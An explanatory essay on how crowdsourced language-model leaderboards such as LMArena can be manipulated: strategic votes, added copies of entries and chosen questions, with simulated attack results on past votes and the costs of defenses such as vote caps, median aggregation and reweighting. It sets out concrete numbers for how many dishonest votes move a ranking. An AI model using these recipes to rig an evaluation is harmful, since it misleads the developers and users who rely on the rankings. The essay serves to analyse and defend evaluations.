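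Scoring the winner only on votes cast after it was chosen removes the luck that helped it win. Under its current rules, Arena marks a privately tested entry's score as preliminary until the entry has received enough votes after its release. If Arena's visitors really do prefer the entry, it will keep that advantage in the new votes. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best version, but Singh and colleagues worry that developers will tailor their products to Arena instead of improving them generally.

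Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was a real example in 2025. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70% raised a language model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena points out, that test uses 500 questions and an automated judge, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement human voters would have noticed.

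Both sides have an interest in this dispute. Many of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own language models in Arena's rankings, and Arena sells evaluations to developers.

### Three strategies

Other strategies use the votes, the list of entries or the questions. The fitted order follows the Borda scores when every pair meets equally often, so Fleisig and colleagues expected Arena-style rankings to share the known weaknesses of Borda's voting rule. The three-group population from the discussion of false models shows how each strategy works. Suppose each pair meets 100 times. A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 90 to 10, and A beats C 60 to 40, so B is first with 130 wins and A is second with 120.

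A's supporters can move A into first place without changing any vote on A. If they reverse 11 of the votes in which its rival B beat C, B drops to 119 wins and falls behind A. This works even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, because the fit uses each reversed vote as evidence about B's utility.

B's supporters benefit from adding copies of C, because B does much better against C than A does. This works only because the Bradley-Terry model is false here. Suppose A beat B 75 to 25 instead. A leads by 135 wins to 115 with one C, but B leads by 205 to 195 with two identical copies.

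Choosing which questions are asked can change a ranking even if every vote is honest. The Bradley-Terry model fits only one utility per entry, so how much each of an entry's strengths counts depends on the mix of questions. Suppose A beats B 45% of the time on English questions and 80% of the time on Hungarian ones, and 200 of their 10,000 comparisons are in Hungarian. B is ahead overall, but about 1,430 more Hungarian questions, all judged sincerely, would put A ahead.

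Real voters have used the first two strategies. Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting effective strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

### Simulated attacks on real votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested these strategies on about 100,000 past LMArena votes on 55 entries. They simulated each strategy for every entry and recorded how far the entry could rise in the ranking.

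| Strategy | Limit | Largest gain | Gains for other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, with the best choice computed each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 rose more than 10 places |
| Votes, by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 rose more than 10 places |
| Added copies | 10 copies | 15 places | Typically 1 to 7 places |
| Chosen questions | 10,000 votes | 15 places | Some rose with only 500 votes |
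| Copies and chosen questions | Both limits | 45 places | 9 rose more than 10 places |

The simple rule is to vote for the favored entry when it appears and for the weaker of the two entries otherwise. This rule moved 15 entries into the top five, compared with eight for the more demanding method. The 45-place gain came from combining copies with chosen questions, without strategic votes. It is an extreme case, since only nine entries rose more than ten places that way.

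Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. Many entries have nearly the same score, so a small change in score can look large when measured by rank. The best predictor of how far strategic votes could lift an entry was the number of rivals within 50 Elo points above it.

The results for chosen questions are probably too high. Fleisig and colleagues picked each entry's best language from its past record, and a language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify. They then added votes by copying those comparisons, so a few lucky wins could appear hundreds of times. In a real attack, new questions would produce new answers, so the entry's record would probably be less one-sided. Their analysis supports this, since entries gained more when their best language had fewer comparisons. The simulated copies of entries also repeat the luck in the original results.

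The attacks on votes assume that the voter knows which entries produced the answers. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move a live ranking, for ethical reasons. Their results show that the fit would respond strongly to these attacks, but not that anyone has carried them out on LMArena.

### Why narrow intervals do not help

The interval formula treats strategic votes like honest ones, so they move the center of the interval and also make it slightly narrower.

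Suppose two equally good entries meet $n$ times and split the votes evenly. The 95% interval for their utility difference is about $\pm3.92/\sqrt{n}$. Adding $m$ dishonest votes for one of them shifts the estimate by about $2m/n$. The shift reaches the edge of the interval when

$$m\approx1.96\sqrt{n}.$$

With 10,000 honest votes, about 200 dishonest ones, or 2%, are enough to make the interval exclude the true value of zero. With a million honest votes, it takes about 2,000, or 0.2%. So the more honest votes there are, the smaller the share of dishonest votes needed to produce a "significant" but false difference.

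More data do make it harder to shift an estimate by a fixed amount. Moving the estimate by 10 Elo points takes about 290 votes in the smaller dataset and 29,000 in the larger one. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. But where entries are nearly tied, a small shift is enough to reorder them. Huang and colleagues report that Min and colleagues found that a few hundred votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking.

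### What defenses cost honest voters

A site can require accounts, check identities and cap the number of votes per person. If each account can cast 20 votes, someone who wants to cast 2,000 needs 100 accounts. Honest visitors have to give up some privacy and go to some trouble, and those who won't register can't vote. A cap also excludes many careful judgments from the most active volunteers, who may be the best informed.

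Tournesol, a nonprofit project whose volunteers compare online videos, limits influence more directly. It fits a separate scale to each contributor's comparisons, rescales these so that they can be combined, and uses a form of median instead of pooling all the votes. In the basic version of such a rule, if $x_k$ is contributor $k$'s utility for an option, the combined utility is the value of $z$ that minimizes

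$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_k|z-x_k|.$$

Each contributor pulls $z$ up or down with the same force, no matter how extreme their $x_k$ is or how many comparisons they made, so adding one contributor can move the result by at most $L$.

This protection also limits the influence of small groups of honest voters. With $L=0.1$, if three people each give an option a utility of 2, the combined utility is only 0.3, and it takes 20 such people to reach 2. The method also needs enough comparisons from each person to fit a scale. An Arena visitor who votes five times links at most six entries out of hundreds, so a prior would have to supply most of that visitor's utilities. And since anyone can open several accounts, Tournesol gives more weight to contributors it has some reason to trust, so honest newcomers count for less.

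Drawing pairs at random makes it harder to concentrate votes on one entry, but visitors can get around this by skipping pairs until that entry appears. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend that sites stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Under that rule, however, someone who can't judge two answers about tax law has to guess or leave. Allowing a limited number of "can't judge" answers and recording them would be fairer, and would also preserve information that is lost when people are forced to choose.

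Pairing models at random doesn't prevent anyone from choosing questions that favor a particular model. The site could group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian questions wouldn't increase that group's weight. But then each vote in a small group has a large effect. If 200 Hungarian votes count as much as 20,000 English ones, each Hungarian vote has a hundred times the weight, and an attacker needs far fewer of them. Weighting groups by their normal share of use avoids this, although someone then has to decide what normal use is. Fixed questions, as in MT-bench, remove the problem, but voters can no longer test what they care about.

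A site can guard against copies by refusing several similar entries from one source. One version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the ranking to "first-party foundation models". This would exclude many copies, but also honest improvements that small groups make to someone else's language model.

Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked entries in the fit. In their preferred setting, a win by the entry ranked $r$ has weight $0.25+0.75/r$. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Under this weighting, a vote for the 20th entry counts 29% as much as a vote for the first, so if voters split evenly between the two, the weighted votes favor the first by 78 to 22. Honest supporters of low-ranked entries lose influence, and the utilities no longer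 predict how often people choose each answer.

The site can also look for voters whose choices always help the same entry. Manipulators can avoid detection by voting honestly most of the time or by dividing the manipulative votes among many people, and honest enthusiasts can look like manipulators. Suppose one voter in a thousand is a manipulator, and a test catches 90% of manipulators but also flags 1% of honest voters. About 92% of the people it flags are honest. Deleting all the flagged voters' votes would exclude many people with unusual tastes, so the site should check those voters more closely first.

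A site that can't tell which votes are dishonest can still choose how many to withstand and widen its intervals to match. With 10,000 close comparisons between two entries, the usual interval is ±0.039. Allowing for 100 added dishonest votes widens it to about ±0.059. The site would then withhold the order of any pair whose widened interval includes zero, so voters would see more ties, including some between entries that do differ.
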